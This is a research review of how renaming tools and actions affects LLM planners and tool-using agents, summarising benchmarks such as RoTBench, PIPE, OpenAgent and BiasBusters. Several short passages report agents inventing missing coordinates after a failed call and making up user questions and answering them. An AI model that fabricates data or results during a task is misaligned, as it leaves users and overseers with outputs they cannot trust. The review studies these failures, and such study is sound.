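Renaming removes no information that a planner needs, because the rules stay complete, but familiar names can help a model find a strategy. On Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often unstacks everything onto the table and then builds the goal from scratch, a well-known method that could be easier to recall when the problem mentions blocks. *Improved Generalized Planning with LLMs through Strategy Refinement and Reflection* (2025) compared names that carried no information with "costumed" domains, whose names were new but meaningful. GPT-4o coped with the costumed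 domains but struggled with the anonymous names, so it was relying on everyday knowledge and not just reciting memorised solutions.

Supplying the original meanings of renamed actions tests whether models fail because they lack those meanings. In 2024, Valmeekam and colleagues told GPT-4 how to translate Mystery Blocksworld back into Blocksworld, but it still solved only 10% of the problems. Obadinma and Zhu instead asked DeepSeek-R1 to work out the ordinary meaning of each deceptive name, then gave it the problem in its own translation. It recovered most of the meanings, even for vocabularies it had failed to plan with, and planned well with the translated problems. DeepSeek-R1 could therefore interpret the names and plan as separate tasks, and its failures came when it had to do both at once.

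False associations from the new names also seem to interfere with planning. Kharlapenko and colleagues recorded QwQ-32B's internal representations of the actions as it reasoned. The representations of the same action under different names grew more alike over roughly the first 7,000 tokens. Inserting the average of these later representations early in the model's reasoning improved accuracy, by up to about ten percentage points for some renamings. Adding random noise in the model's early layers also helped, presumably because it weakened the words' usual meanings.

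Building up a new vocabulary in this way takes a lot of text. QwQ-32B used an average of 3,633 tokens per puzzle with the ordinary names and 16,186 with one set of misleading words. Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer when random strings replaced the names, and it sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens, so some of its failures may have occurred because it ran out of tokens. Even when an agent reaches the same plan with both sets of names, neutral names can make the plan slower and more expensive to produce.

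A model can avoid this extra reasoning if it recognises a familiar problem. When random strings disguised the puzzle, QwQ-32B identified it as Blocksworld, translated the strings and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Such recognition is useful, but success that depends on it is weak evidence of how the model would handle an unfamiliar problem.

Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro regularly identified four of the eight disguised domains in its reasoning, including Blocksworld and Sokoban, and never identified the other four. Renaming reduced the number of tasks it solved by seven in each group, from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the unrecognised ones, where the losses per domain were 4, 1, 1 and 1. This suggests that recognition doesn't explain why the model did so well when names were replaced with random strings.

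Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more delivery tasks with random strings than with ordinary names, but 18 fewer tasks in the other domains combined, so at least 22 of the 360 tasks had a different outcome. Some of these outcomes might also have changed if the model had tried again with the same names, but we can't tell how many from one attempt per task.

A model trained specifically to plan can fail more simply, by continuing to use the original action names after they have been changed. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a planner, fine-tuned on ordinary Blocksworld and other domains, that scored zero on the disguised version for this reason. Its output was invariant to the renaming when it should have been equivariant. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) also found that fine-tuned planners depended closely on the surface form of their problems, but warns that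 its test combined several changes. Giving each problem fresh anonymous names removed the names' meaning, prevented the model from learning any symbol across problems, and changed how the text was split into tokens.

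## Do agents still find the right tool when tools are renamed?

Agents often find the right tool after a developer renames it, but results vary widely. When tools had neutral names, agents using large models lost only about 3% of their performance if the descriptions were specific, but failed nearly every task if the descriptions were generic. Some small models lost over 40% of their correct choices even with intact descriptions.

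Suppose a developer renames `get_forecast` to `function_02`, and the weather agent then fails to call it when a user asks about tomorrow's rain. This could happen for three reasons:

- The description says only "weather service", so the old name held the only useful information.
- The description is clear, but the model doesn't make proper use of it and calls another tool on the list.
- The model picks the right tool but calls it `get_forecast`, a name that no longer exists.

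All three cases have the same success rate but need different remedies. A better description would solve the first problem but might not help with the third.

### RoTBench

Junjie Ye and colleagues introduced RoTBench in 2024 to test how well models use tools whose names have been altered. It has 105 test cases and 568 tools, and researchers still use its five levels of noise as a benchmark. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) propose renaming tools to suit each model. They ran four small open models on all five levels. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model selected the right tool. The examples show how each level could change the weather agent's forecast tool.

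| Level | Change to the names | Example | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | `get_forecast` | 12.4 | 49.5 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| Slight | Characters added, dropped or substituted | `get_forcast` | 13.3 | 33.3 | 34.8 | 37.1 |
| Medium | Reversed or random strings | `tsacerof_teg`, `abc` | 11.4 | 28.1 | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Heavy | Names shuffled among tools | `get_weather` | 21.9 | 47.6 | 47.6 | 48.6 |
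| Union | A random mix of these, for tools and arguments | Any of the above | 8.6 | 41.9 | 50.5 | 46.7 |

The levels are not in order of difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B falls from 58.1% to 31.9% with meaningless names, but only to 48.6% with shuffled ones. In a longer version of the test, where the model sees two earlier turns before choosing, it scores 42.8% with ordinary names, 25.7% with meaningless names and 31.4% with shuffled names.

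Lee and colleagues conclude that small models rely mainly on names to choose tools. They think meaningless names do the most damage because such names resemble nothing the models have seen. Shuffled names do less damage because they still look like real tool names, even though they are attached to the wrong tools. The models reach full performance only when the names fit the tools.

Two results are hard to explain in this way. A spelling mistake barely changes what a name means, yet Llama 3.1 8B loses 21 points at the Slight level, compared with 26 when the names are meaningless. If the shuffled names came from other tools on the same list, a model that chose only by name would nearly always be wrong, so Llama must often have chosen by description to score as it did.

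Both results could be explained by models having trouble writing unusual names. A model may pick the right tool but "correct" `get_forcast` to `get_forecast`, which counts as a failure. A shuffled name is an ordinary string, so it is easy to copy.

Some evidence suggests that scores on this benchmark depend heavily on whether a model can write tool calls correctly. In a separate test with the ordinary names, Lee and colleagues used software that blocks any output other than a correctly formatted call to a listed tool. Qwen2.5-3B's score rose from 12.4% to 65.7%, Qwen2.5-7B's from 49.5% to 78.1% and Llama 3.1 8B's from 58.1% to 64.8%. Many of the Qwen models' original failures were therefore mistakes in format. Repeating this test with the altered names would show how much they still lower scores when a model cannot misspell the tool it chooses.

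With 105 cases, a score near 50% has a standard error of about five percentage points. The fall from 58.1% to 31.9% is much too large to be chance, but the difference between the Heavy and Union levels for Llama 3.1 8B could easily be.

Random strings did more harm than real words in tool selection, whereas most recent planning experiments found the reverse. A planner has to reason with the new names over many steps, so a word with the wrong associations can interfere repeatedly, while an agent choosing a tool only has to match a description to the request and copy one name. The planning experiments also included much larger models that reason at length.

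### How much the description matters

In *Live API-Bench*, Elder, Murthi and colleagues (2025) built three sets of working tools to answer questions that people had written about 11 databases, on subjects such as Californian schools and Formula 1. They then compared the effect of neutral names on each set.

| Set | Tools available per question | Calls needed per question | What a tool does |
|---|---|---|---|
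| SLOT | 7 | 2.7 | A general operation, such as filtering or sorting a table |
| SEL | 49 on average | 2.9 | A narrower operation, such as retrieving one particular column |
| REST | 125 on average | 1 | Answers one specific kind of question |

A typical REST tool has the description "Get free meal count ratio for a given county". Its long original name repeats much of this wording, so it adds little to the description.

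The researchers replaced every tool name with a string such as `FUNC_7` and every argument name with one such as `ARG_2`. They tested agents built on models such as GPT-4o that make one tool call at a time and read the result before making the next. Performance fell by about 3% on REST, but to nearly zero on SLOT and SEL.

Elder and colleagues attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are specific in REST and much more generic in the other two sets. The difference is somewhat less striking because the agents already did badly on SLOT and SEL. With the original names, they completed 6% to 15% of SLOT tasks and 5% to 17% of SEL tasks, compared with 32% to 50% of REST tasks.

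The sets also differ in the number of calls they require, but this can explain only a small part of the collapse. Suppose neutral names reduce GPT-4o's success on REST from 50% to 47%, a relative loss of 6%. If each call in a longer task independently reduced success by the same proportion, a task with 2.9 calls would succeed 0.94^2.9, or 84%, as often as before. The agents would then lose about a sixth of their successes, but they actually lost almost all of them.

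The explanation based on descriptions is convincing for SEL, which has a separate retrieval tool for every column of a table. Each tool's original name identifies the column it returns, so an agent that sees only `FUNC_31` has to rely on whatever brief description the column has.

The explanation is weaker for SLOT because there are only seven tools, and the sorting tool's description plainly says that it sorts data. But the description also refers to one of the tool's arguments as `key_name`. If the researchers renamed the arguments and left the descriptions unchanged, this one would have referred to an argument that no longer existed. Renaming tools and arguments separately would show which change caused the failures.

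Sometimes a test should remove the information in names because the agent is supposed to obtain it in another way. *EO-Gym*, the test environment for satellite-image agents, replaced the names of image files with meaningless codes. Otherwise, an agent might have read an image's date or place from the file name instead of using its tools.

### Renaming one familiar tool

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a tool changes after an agent has learned to use it, a problem they call OpenAgent. They built a simulated map service with 12 tools and data on places in Beijing, and replaced the place names with random strings so that no model could answer from memory. Their tests fall into four tiers: perceiving the task and its tools, interacting with them, reasoning, and recognising what is possible or what carries over to a new domain. All the renaming tests are in the first tier.

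The researchers compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B: the original model, one fine-tuned on worked examples, and one trained by reinforcement learning with rewards mainly for correct answers. Each test changed one of three tools, which looked up coordinates, calculated distances or gave ticket prices. The table shows the percentage of 880 questions each model answered correctly, averaged over the three tools. Both trained models were tested at the end of their training.

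| Change to one tool | Original model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 82 | 91 |
| Synonym, such as `lookup_location_latlong` for `search_map_coordinates` | 27 | 79 | 90 |
| Noise, such as `search_for_map_coordinates` | 29 | 77 | 91 |
| Anonymous identifier, such as `Tool_c3d8` | 22 | 65 | 86 |
| Familiar name given a different function | 21 | 50 | 69 |

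Synonyms and noise did little damage on average, and the model trained by reinforcement learning performed well even with anonymous identifiers. Only one of the 12 tools was changed, and many questions don't need it, so changing all 12 would probably do more damage.

The average for noise hides a large drop for one tool. Changing `get_adult_cost_by_name` to `get_1_adult_cost_by_name` cut the fine-tuned model's score from 82% to 67%, while changing it to `fetch_grownup_price_using_name`, which looks completely different, cut it only to 79%. Small changes weren't always worse, since adding "for" to `search_map_coordinates` did almost no harm and a synonym for that tool lowered the score by seven points. But the first example suggests that a new name can be hard to use because it is so close to the old one, which may also have been true of the spelling mistakes in RoTBench.

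Lv and colleagues argue that fine-tuning on examples teaches a model to match familiar names, whereas reinforcement learning forces it to read the descriptions. The results for reinforcement learning fit this account, but those for fine-tuning are less clear because the original model also depended on names. With anonymous identifiers, the original model lost 24% of its correct answers and the fine-tuned model lost 21%.

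The researchers also write that robustness declines with further training, but their detailed results don't show a steady decline. With anonymous identifiers, the fine-tuned model kept 74% of its ordinary score after 200 training steps and 79% after 800. With familiar names that had changed function, the share rose from 53% to 61%.

In the last row of the table, the tool that does the job gets a synonym as its new name, and a useless tool is added under the old name as a trap. For example, `calculate_distance_by_coords` is now described as a tool that always returns the distance between Beijing and Shanghai and is only for testing connections. The synonyms are the same as in the second row, so we can estimate the trap's effect by comparing the two rows. For the fine-tuned model, the synonyms alone lower the score by about four points, and the trap lowers it by another 29.

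In one published run, the model wrote that it would use the fixed distance between Beijing and Shanghai, called the useless tool and gave its output as the answer. The model repeated information from the tool's description, so it had evidently read the description and still chose the wrong tool. A wrong call therefore doesn't prove that a model overlooked the description.

Not every failure in this test comes from following the old name. When the trap involved the coordinate tool, the model trained by reinforcement learning almost never called the useless tool, but it still scored 18 points lower than with the synonym alone. It also made fewer calls per question than usual, so it may have been skipping the step.

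### Calling a tool that no longer exists

The fine-tuned model sometimes kept calling a tool by its old name after that name was no longer on the list. In one example, the coordinate tool had been renamed `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the model called `search_map_coordinates` and received the error "No registered". It then made up the missing coordinates and passed them to the distance tool, rather than checking the list and trying again.

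When the names were anonymous, the fine-tuned model's share of invalid calls rose from well under 1% to between 6% and 9%, depending on which tool had changed. Some of its lost accuracy therefore came from failed calls rather than from choosing the wrong tool from the list.

An error message can help an agent recover, particularly if it gives the new name. Lv and colleagues tested this by making a familiar tool return an error while another tool on the list could do the same job. They compared a message that said only that the tool was unavailable with one that also named the replacement.

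| Error message | Original model | Fine-tuned on examples | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool unavailable | 22 | 55 | 68 |
| Tool unavailable, with the name of its replacement | 23 | 57 | 89 |

When the error message named the replacement tool, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored almost as high as its usual 91%. The fine-tuned model's score hardly changed, and it often continued as if the first call had worked. A developer who renames a tool can make the old name return an error that gives the new name, but this helps only if the model acts on the error.

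Researchers can easily count calls to missing tools by checking each call against the tool list, but published categories don't always separate these calls from other errors. Lee and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the errors of Llama 3.1 8B on another benchmark, MetaTool. They define one category as plausible names of tools that don't exist, but their instructions to GPT-4.1-mini also include any wrong choice of an existing tool with a similar name. The counts for this category therefore mix invented names with confusion between real ones.

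In one test, a search program corrected calls to invented tool names by substituting the listed tool that shared the most words with the call. This left Llama 3.1 8B's score on RoTBench at 58.1% with the ordinary names and raised no other model's score by more than two points. A search that compares only names would be even less useful after neutral renaming, because `get_forecast` and `function_02` have no words in common.

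Some agents have to search a large collection for suitable tools before choosing one. If the search index contains only names, neutral names make it impossible to find the right tool by matching words. If the index also contains descriptions, a request for a forecast can still match the word "forecast" in the description of `function_02`. An agent can find the right tool and still call it incorrectly, so a test that measures only the final result cannot show which stage failed.

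### When the description is false

Clear descriptions protect an agent from uninformative tool names, but only if the descriptions are accurate. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 50 tasks. Half came from APEX-Agents, a benchmark of professional work in banking, consulting and law, and half from Toolathlon, a benchmark of tasks in everyday software.

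The researchers altered one of four things at a time: the user's request, the written procedures for the task, the context from earlier steps, or the information about the tools. They removed something relevant, added something irrelevant or made something incorrect. Averaged over all these changes, success fell from 70.3% to 55.0% on APEX-Agents and from 25.0% to 18.4% on Toolathlon. Most of the changes did not involve names, so these figures are weak evidence about the effect of renaming.

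Some changes to tools alter only the name the agent sees, by changing capital letters, inserting a hyphen or substituting another plausible name, while the software behind the tool still accepts only the original name. This isn't relabelling in the strict sense, because an agent that copies the name it sees gets an error and has to guess the real one. Remembering a tool's usual name causes failures after a genuine renaming, but it could help here.

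Xu and colleagues looked more closely at one model, Hunyuan-3-High. Incorrect information about tools made its successful runs more expensive than any other kind of change did, which fits the repeated guessing the researchers saw. Among the changes to tools, rewriting a description reduced success about four times as much as adding or removing a tool. The researchers explain that a tool with a false description still runs and returns a result, so the agent gets no sign that it has misunderstood the tool.

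This comparison covers a single model and doesn't include a genuine renaming, so we can't conclude from it whether false descriptions are worse than misleading names. The explanation is still plausible and agrees with the results from the map service. An agent that calls a missing tool gets an error and has a chance to correct itself, whereas one that calls the wrong tool may get a number that looks normal. Few agents seem to check. Xu and colleagues examined 30 runs, covering 13 tasks, in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed the changed version of a task it had completed in its original form. They found that the model rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on without verifying it.

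## Does training on recorded agent runs tie skill to tool names?

Fine-tuning a model on recorded runs often ties its skill to the action names in those runs, though the effect varies widely. One trained model's score on a shopping task fell from 61 to 4 when researchers replaced "search" and "click" with synonyms. Four newer models kept most of what they had learned about shopping, but renaming the actions in household tasks eliminated the entire benefit of their training.

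### Learning from recorded runs

A common way to improve a small model is to have it imitate a stronger one. Researchers record the stronger model's runs (or trajectories) on many tasks, often discard the failures, and train the small model to reproduce the recorded actions. Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?*, write the training loss as the average of −log π(a | h), where h is everything in the run so far and a is the recorded next action. The loss falls as the model gives more probability to the recorded text, which includes the tool's name. Developers then usually test the model in the same environments, with the same names.

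Suppose every recorded run offers the weather agent `get_weather` and `get_forecast`. One model learns to use the tools' descriptions, and chooses `get_forecast` because its description covers future dates. Another learns only to call the tool named `get_forecast` when a question contains words like "tomorrow". If both models give the recorded calls the same probability, they have the same loss, so training doesn't favour the first. They also get the same score in any test that keeps the names, but only the first still works after a developer renames the tools. The second relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right choice in training but isn't what makes the choice right.

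Tajdini and colleagues apply the same argument to reinforcement learning, where the two models would earn the same reward, and add that a tool's position in the list can also serve as a shortcut. The argument shows that training on a fixed interface doesn't prevent shortcuts, but not that models take them. The map-service model that Lv and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning could have learned such shortcuts, but it lost little accuracy when one tool had an anonymous identifier.

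There is some evidence that names and formats are the easiest part of a recorded run to learn. In *Agent-FLAN*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 on agent data. The loss on the fixed format soon became low, while the loss on the content stayed high (0.04 against 0.54). The model also learned to select the right function name faster than it learned to reason. It is therefore plausible that the model learned to choose tools by name without using their descriptions, but a model that read the descriptions well would also learn the names quickly.

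### Renaming the actions in 16 environments

Gu and colleagues designed a test called PIPE (Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation) to tell the two kinds of model apart. It covers six environments from the AgentBench benchmark and ten from the AgentGym benchmark, with tasks such as household chores, online shopping, database queries and simulated science experiments. Each agent attempts the tasks with the original action names, with synonyms, and with the symbols z1, z2 and so on.

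A program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in everything the agent reads and translates the agent's calls back into the original actions, so the tasks and their results stay the same. The descriptions of the actions are also unchanged, and several reviewers checked that each synonym kept the original meaning. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error. In three of the 16 environments, the program doesn't rename the actions, only a marker in the agent's output, such as the word "Action:".

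The first trained models in the test are the AgentLM series. Their developers fine-tuned Llama 2 on AgentInstruct, a collection of 1,866 runs from the six AgentBench environments. The table gives scores on WebShop, where an agent has two actions, `search` and `click`. The score reflects how well the product the agent picks meets the request.

| Model | Original names | Synonyms (`query`, `select`) | Symbols (`z1`, `z2`) |
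|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| AgentLM-7B | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14B | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70B | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |

With the original names, every AgentLM model beat all three GPT models. With synonyms, the AgentLM models failed almost completely, while the GPT models scored about as well as before. The results with symbols are less informative because GPT-5-mini, which is in the group not trained on recorded agent runs, also failed with them.

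The losses were most extreme on WebShop, but AgentLM-70B's score on database questions also fell, from 42 to 2 with synonyms and to 13 with symbols. The two smaller AgentLM models did at least as well on database questions after renaming as before. On questions about a knowledge graph, the AgentLM models lost between 5 and 9 points on average, while GPT-3.5's score rose from 35 to about 46.

The comparison doesn't include Llama 2. The trained and untrained models come from different companies and differ in many ways, so the table can't show how much of AgentLM's weakness came from its training.

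Tajdini and colleagues confirmed the collapse with AgentLM-7B, then fixed it with further training. Before that training, renaming the two actions to `find` and `press` cut the model's score from 78.9 to 5.5 in their version of WebShop. However, the same model, also without the further training, scored 75.7 when an adapter showed it neutral names and translated its calls back. This is hard to reconcile with its score of 2.4 under symbols in PIPE. The adapter may have let through calls that used the old names, which PIPE rejects, but this is only a guess.

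### The same models before and after training

Gu and colleagues used AgentGym for a better comparison. They tested two sizes of Qwen3 (8 and 14 billion parameters) and two of Gemma 3 (4 and 12 billion) before and after fine-tuning them on its recorded runs. Across all ten environments, renaming lowered the average score by 1.9 points before training and by 8.1 points after it. More than half of the 8.1-point loss came from two environments, ALFWorld (household chores) and SciWorld (science experiments).

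The table averages the scores of the four models in four environments. In BabyAI, an agent follows instructions on a grid.

| Environment | Before training: original / synonyms / symbols | After training: original / synonyms / symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 32 / 32 / 32 | 46 / 31 / 23 |
| SciWorld | 50 / 46 / 43 | 84 / 61 / 54 |
| BabyAI | 72 / 76 / 77 | 83 / 79 / 79 |
| WebShop | 16 / 12 / 13 | 87 / 73 / 80 |

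In ALFWorld, training added 14 points with the original names and nothing with synonyms. With symbols, the trained models did worse than the untrained ones. In SciWorld, training added 33 points with the original names, about 15 with synonyms and 11 with symbols. In WebShop, at least 85% of the gain remained with either synonyms or symbols, so the models had learned a lot about shopping that didn't depend on the two action names.

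These results largely answer the objection that renaming simply makes the tasks harder. Some of the new names are awkward. SciWorld has 26 actions, so an agent must track symbols up to z26, and the synonyms for "open" and "pour" are "unseal" and "decant". But before training, the same names lowered the models' SciWorld scores by only 4 to 7 points, compared with 23 to 30 after training. This difference may be exaggerated because models with higher scores have more points to lose, but that can't explain why the trained models fell below the untrained ones in ALFWorld.

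A second objection is that AgentLM is built on Llama 2, a model from 2023. The newer models lost far less on WebShop, but they were also trained on 3,930 recorded shopping runs, compared with 351 for AgentLM, so we can't tell whether the better models or the additional data made the difference. None of the four models has more than 14 billion parameters, and we can infer little from these results about today's strongest agents, whose training is much broader.

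Some scores rose after renaming. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 47 on BabyAI with the original names, 58 with synonyms and 71 with symbols. In other environments, training did more harm than renaming. With the original names, Qwen3-14B solved every Wordle puzzle before training but only 32% afterwards. Wordle has only 25 tasks and two other tests have 20, so a single task changes the score by four or five points.

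Gu and colleagues suggest that a model learns what actions mean when it sees many runs with few actions, and memorises names when it has to learn many actions from limited data. The AgentGym results on WebShop, which has two actions, ALFWorld, which has 13, and SciWorld, which has 26, fit this explanation. But a set of weather tools in AgentGym has 19 actions and only 311 recorded runs, or about 16 runs per action compared with 82 in SciWorld. Renaming those tools lowered the trained models' scores by less than six points. The number of actions also doesn't easily explain AgentLM's collapse on WebShop, which has only two.

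### Repeating the old name

In the typical failure, a trained agent keeps using a name that no longer exists. In one WebShop run, the available actions were `find` and `press`, but the agent tried to `click` on a filter. It received an error message that `click` was invalid and that it should use `press`, then used `click` again. In ALFWorld, an agent wrote "go to desk 1", received an instruction to use "navigate to", and then wrote "go to drawer 1".

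In SciWorld, when synonyms replaced the tool names, the trained Gemma 3 4B called old names an average of 13 times per task, up from 0.15 before training. Qwen3-8B called them 3.7 times, up from 0.01. A recorded SciWorld run has about 20 steps, so Gemma probably wasted a large part of its attempts.

An agent that writes `click` when it should write `press` has chosen the right action but used the wrong name for it. Its score therefore understates its skill at the task, though its failure to follow a plain correction is a separate weakness. Lv and colleagues suggest that this weakness arises because every call works in clean recorded runs, so the training includes no examples where an error message should change the model's next action.

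A model's earlier training can also lead it to use old names. In SQLGym, a set of database tasks, an agent has to put its query in a code block marked `sql`, which PIPE changes to `query` or `z`. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 3 4B used the old marker 6.9 times per task in the synonym version, presumably because `sql` blocks are common in text about programming. Fine-tuning reduced this to 0.4 for Gemma, but raised it from almost zero to 2.3 for Qwen3-8B.

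Some failures don't involve an old name. In one database task, an agent had to find how many medals the United States had won. It replied with the column heading "Total" without running a query, then made up more questions from the user and answered them too. The renaming seems to have disrupted the whole pattern of the exchange.

### Measuring the preference for old names

Gu and colleagues also measured what agents do when the old names still work. They offered every action under two names, the original and a synonym, and counted how often an agent used each. If o is the number of calls under original names in a task and s the number under synonyms, the task's ratio is (o + 1)/(s + 1). Adding 1 avoids division by zero. Interface Reliance is the geometric mean of these ratios over K tasks:

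IR = exp[(1/K) Σₖ log((oₖ + 1)/(sₖ + 1))].

Suppose an agent makes 20 calls in one task, all under original names, and one call in another, under a synonym. The ratios are 21 and 0.5, so the agent's Interface Reliance is √(21 × 0.5), or about 3.2. An ordinary average would give 10.75, almost all of it from the longer task. A value of 1 means no overall preference. Each task runs in two versions, one listing the original names first and the other listing the synonyms first, so that a preference for the first name listed cancels out.

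In SciWorld, training raised Interface Reliance from 0.88 to 7.69 for Gemma 3 4B and from 0.53 to 2.65 for Qwen3-8B. Before training, Gemma had slightly preferred the synonyms and Qwen had clearly preferred them. In Wordle, all values stayed close to 1. The highest value in the study, 15.5, came from the middle-sized AgentLM model in AgentBench's version of ALFWorld. Only markers change in that environment and two others, so the figure reflects reliance on a format, not on the names of household actions.

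A value near 1 doesn't show that an agent can work without the original names. On WebShop, the two larger AgentLM models had values of 1.00 and 0.93, yet both failed when they had only synonyms. An agent that always uses whichever name comes first gets a value of 1, and so does one that makes no valid calls. Values from different environments are also hard to compare because they depend on the number of calls in the task. An agent that uses only original names gets a value of 2 in a task with one call and 21 in a task with 20 calls.

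Dependence on names can rise and then partly fall during training. Gu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentInstruct and tested it after each. On database tasks, its score with the original names rose at first, while its scores with new names fell and its Interface Reliance increased. Later, the scores with new names recovered and Interface Reliance declined a little. On operating-system tasks, the recovery was weaker and occurred mainly when the new names were symbols. In SciWorld, neither Qwen3-8B nor Gemma 3 4B closed the gap between scores with original and new names in eight passes.

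A developer who keeps the version that scores best under the original names may therefore pick one that depends heavily on those names. Longer training might help, but the SciWorld results show that it doesn't do so reliably.

### Does separating format from reasoning help?

Chen and colleagues designed Agent-FLAN to stop models from overfitting to the format of agent data. They rewrote the usual template of thought, action and input as ordinary conversation, which raised a Llama 2 model's score on a tool-use test from 61.8 to 64.9. They also gave less weight to skills the model learned quickly, and added examples meant to stop it from inventing tool calls.

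Gu and colleagues found that renaming often affected the Agent-FLAN model less than AgentLM. They suggest that this fits Agent-FLAN's design, but stress that the link is only a correlation. A simpler explanation is that Agent-FLAN's scores were mostly low to begin with. With the original names, it scored 0 on ALFWorld, 2.5 on the knowledge graph and 6.3 on operating-system tasks, so renaming could not lower these scores much. On WebShop, its score fell from 46.1 to 13.6 with synonyms and 0 with symbols.

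In *AgentRefine*, Fu, He and colleagues (2025) provide stronger evidence that Agent-FLAN's data does not prevent the problem. They trained Llama 3 8B on data from Agent-FLAN and from AgentGym, both of which include ALFWorld. They then slightly reworded ALFWorld's actions and adjusted the environment to accept the new wording. The table shows the percentage of 134 tasks each model completed.

| Change in wording | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Agent-FLAN data | AgentGym data | AgentRefine data |
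|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 44.8 |
| "clean X with Y" becomes "clean X using Y", likewise for "heat" and "cool" | 23.1 | 21.6 | 29.1 | 50.0 |
| "go to" becomes "move to" | 24.6 | 51.4 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| "take X from Y" becomes "from Y take X" | 17.9 | 27.6 | 32.8 | 54.5 |
| No space between an item's name and number | 17.9 | 52.2 | 38.8 | 45.5 |

When "with" was changed to "using", the model trained on Agent-FLAN data completed two-thirds fewer tasks and did no better than Llama 3 8B Instruct, which had none of this training. Replacing the verb "go" did much less damage, so the size of a change in meaning doesn't predict the harm. Fu and colleagues mostly trained the base version of Llama 3, so the comparison with the Instruct model isn't a true before-and-after test. Still, only about 2% of the Agent-FLAN data came from ALFWorld, and a model trained without that part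 completed only 1.5% of the tasks. Most of the first model's skill at ALFWorld must have come from those few hundred examples, and much of that skill depended on their exact wording.

The last column shows a model trained on artificial runs from many different invented environments, in which the agent makes mistakes and corrects them. Fu and colleagues credit the corrections with making the model more robust. However, across the same changes, a model they trained on runs without corrections succeeded 39% to 54% of the time, compared with 40% to 57% for one trained on the same amount of data with corrections. The AgentRefine data also contains no runs from ALFWorld, so the model had never learned to rely on the original wording.

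## How do agents choose among tools that do the same job?

In most of the renaming experiments so far, one tool or action was right and the others were wrong. When several tools would work equally well, language models seldom divide their calls evenly among them. The models favour particular providers, and often pick the first tool listed if the tools look alike. This doesn't harm the user if the tools are interchangeable, but it affects which companies get paid, and vendors can exploit it by rewriting their tools' descriptions. Spreading calls evenly isn't always better, though, because tools that look alike can differ greatly in what they deliver.

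### Measuring an uneven choice

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on real services from RapidAPI, a marketplace where developers can charge for each request. They built ten groups of five services that do the same job, such as forecasting the weather or converting an address into coordinates. To form a group, they searched for services with similar documentation, had GPT-4 flag any that didn't belong, and checked the result by hand. Each group has 100 questions that all five services can answer. Each model chose a service for every question five times, with the list rotated by one place each time so that every service came first once.

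The researchers measure how uneven the choices are with the total variation distance. If there are K services and service i receives a share Pᵢ of the choices, the distance from equal use is

δ = ½ Σᵢ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

δ is the share of choices that would have to move to other services to make all services equally used. Suppose an agent gives five weather services 60%, 10%, 10%, 10% and 10% of its calls. An equal share is 20%, so the differences are 40, 10, 10, 10 and 10 percentage points. Half their sum is 40 points, so δ = 0.4. With five services, δ reaches its maximum of 0.8 when one service gets every call.

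The same formula measures position preference if Pᵢ is the share of choices that go to whichever service is in place i. An agent that always calls the same provider scores 0.8 for providers and 0 for positions, because the rotation moves that provider through every place. These scores are reversed for an agent that always takes the first service on the list. The table gives the averages over the ten groups.

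| Model | Provider preference | Position preference |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Every model had both preferences. Position mattered most in the groups where no provider stood out, as if the models were using it to break ties. Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two scores for each model, which gives values from 0.25 to 0.38. Even an agent that always picks the same provider, or always picks whichever is listed first, averages only 0.4.

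Among the services that convert addresses into coordinates, some received about ten times as many calls as others. Models from different companies mostly favoured the same services, which suggests that their preferences have common causes. But families of models still differ in how they choose among equivalent tools, and *AgentProv* (2026) uses these differences to help auditors check which model an online provider is running.

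Making a model's output more random helped only a little. When the researchers raised GPT-3.5's temperature, which controls this randomness, from 0 to 2, its average score fell from 0.35 to about 0.29.

### Changing names and descriptions

To find out where the preferences came from, Blankenstein and colleagues altered the listings and measured how much the choices of Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 changed. They used the same formula, with each service's original share in place of 1/K.

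In one test, the researchers replaced every tool name with 20 random characters. In another, they shuffled the five names within each group. Both changes generally affected the models' choices less than editing the descriptions did, and their effects varied a lot from group to group. If the models had chosen tools mainly for their names, their choices would have followed the shuffled names.

Descriptions had a larger effect. Scrambling the text that describes the tools and their arguments shifted 45% of Gemini's choices. Scrambling only the most popular service's description shifted 42%, and swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted 34%. These are averages, and the effects varied widely between groups. In one group the swap reversed the popularity of the two services, while in another it changed almost nothing.

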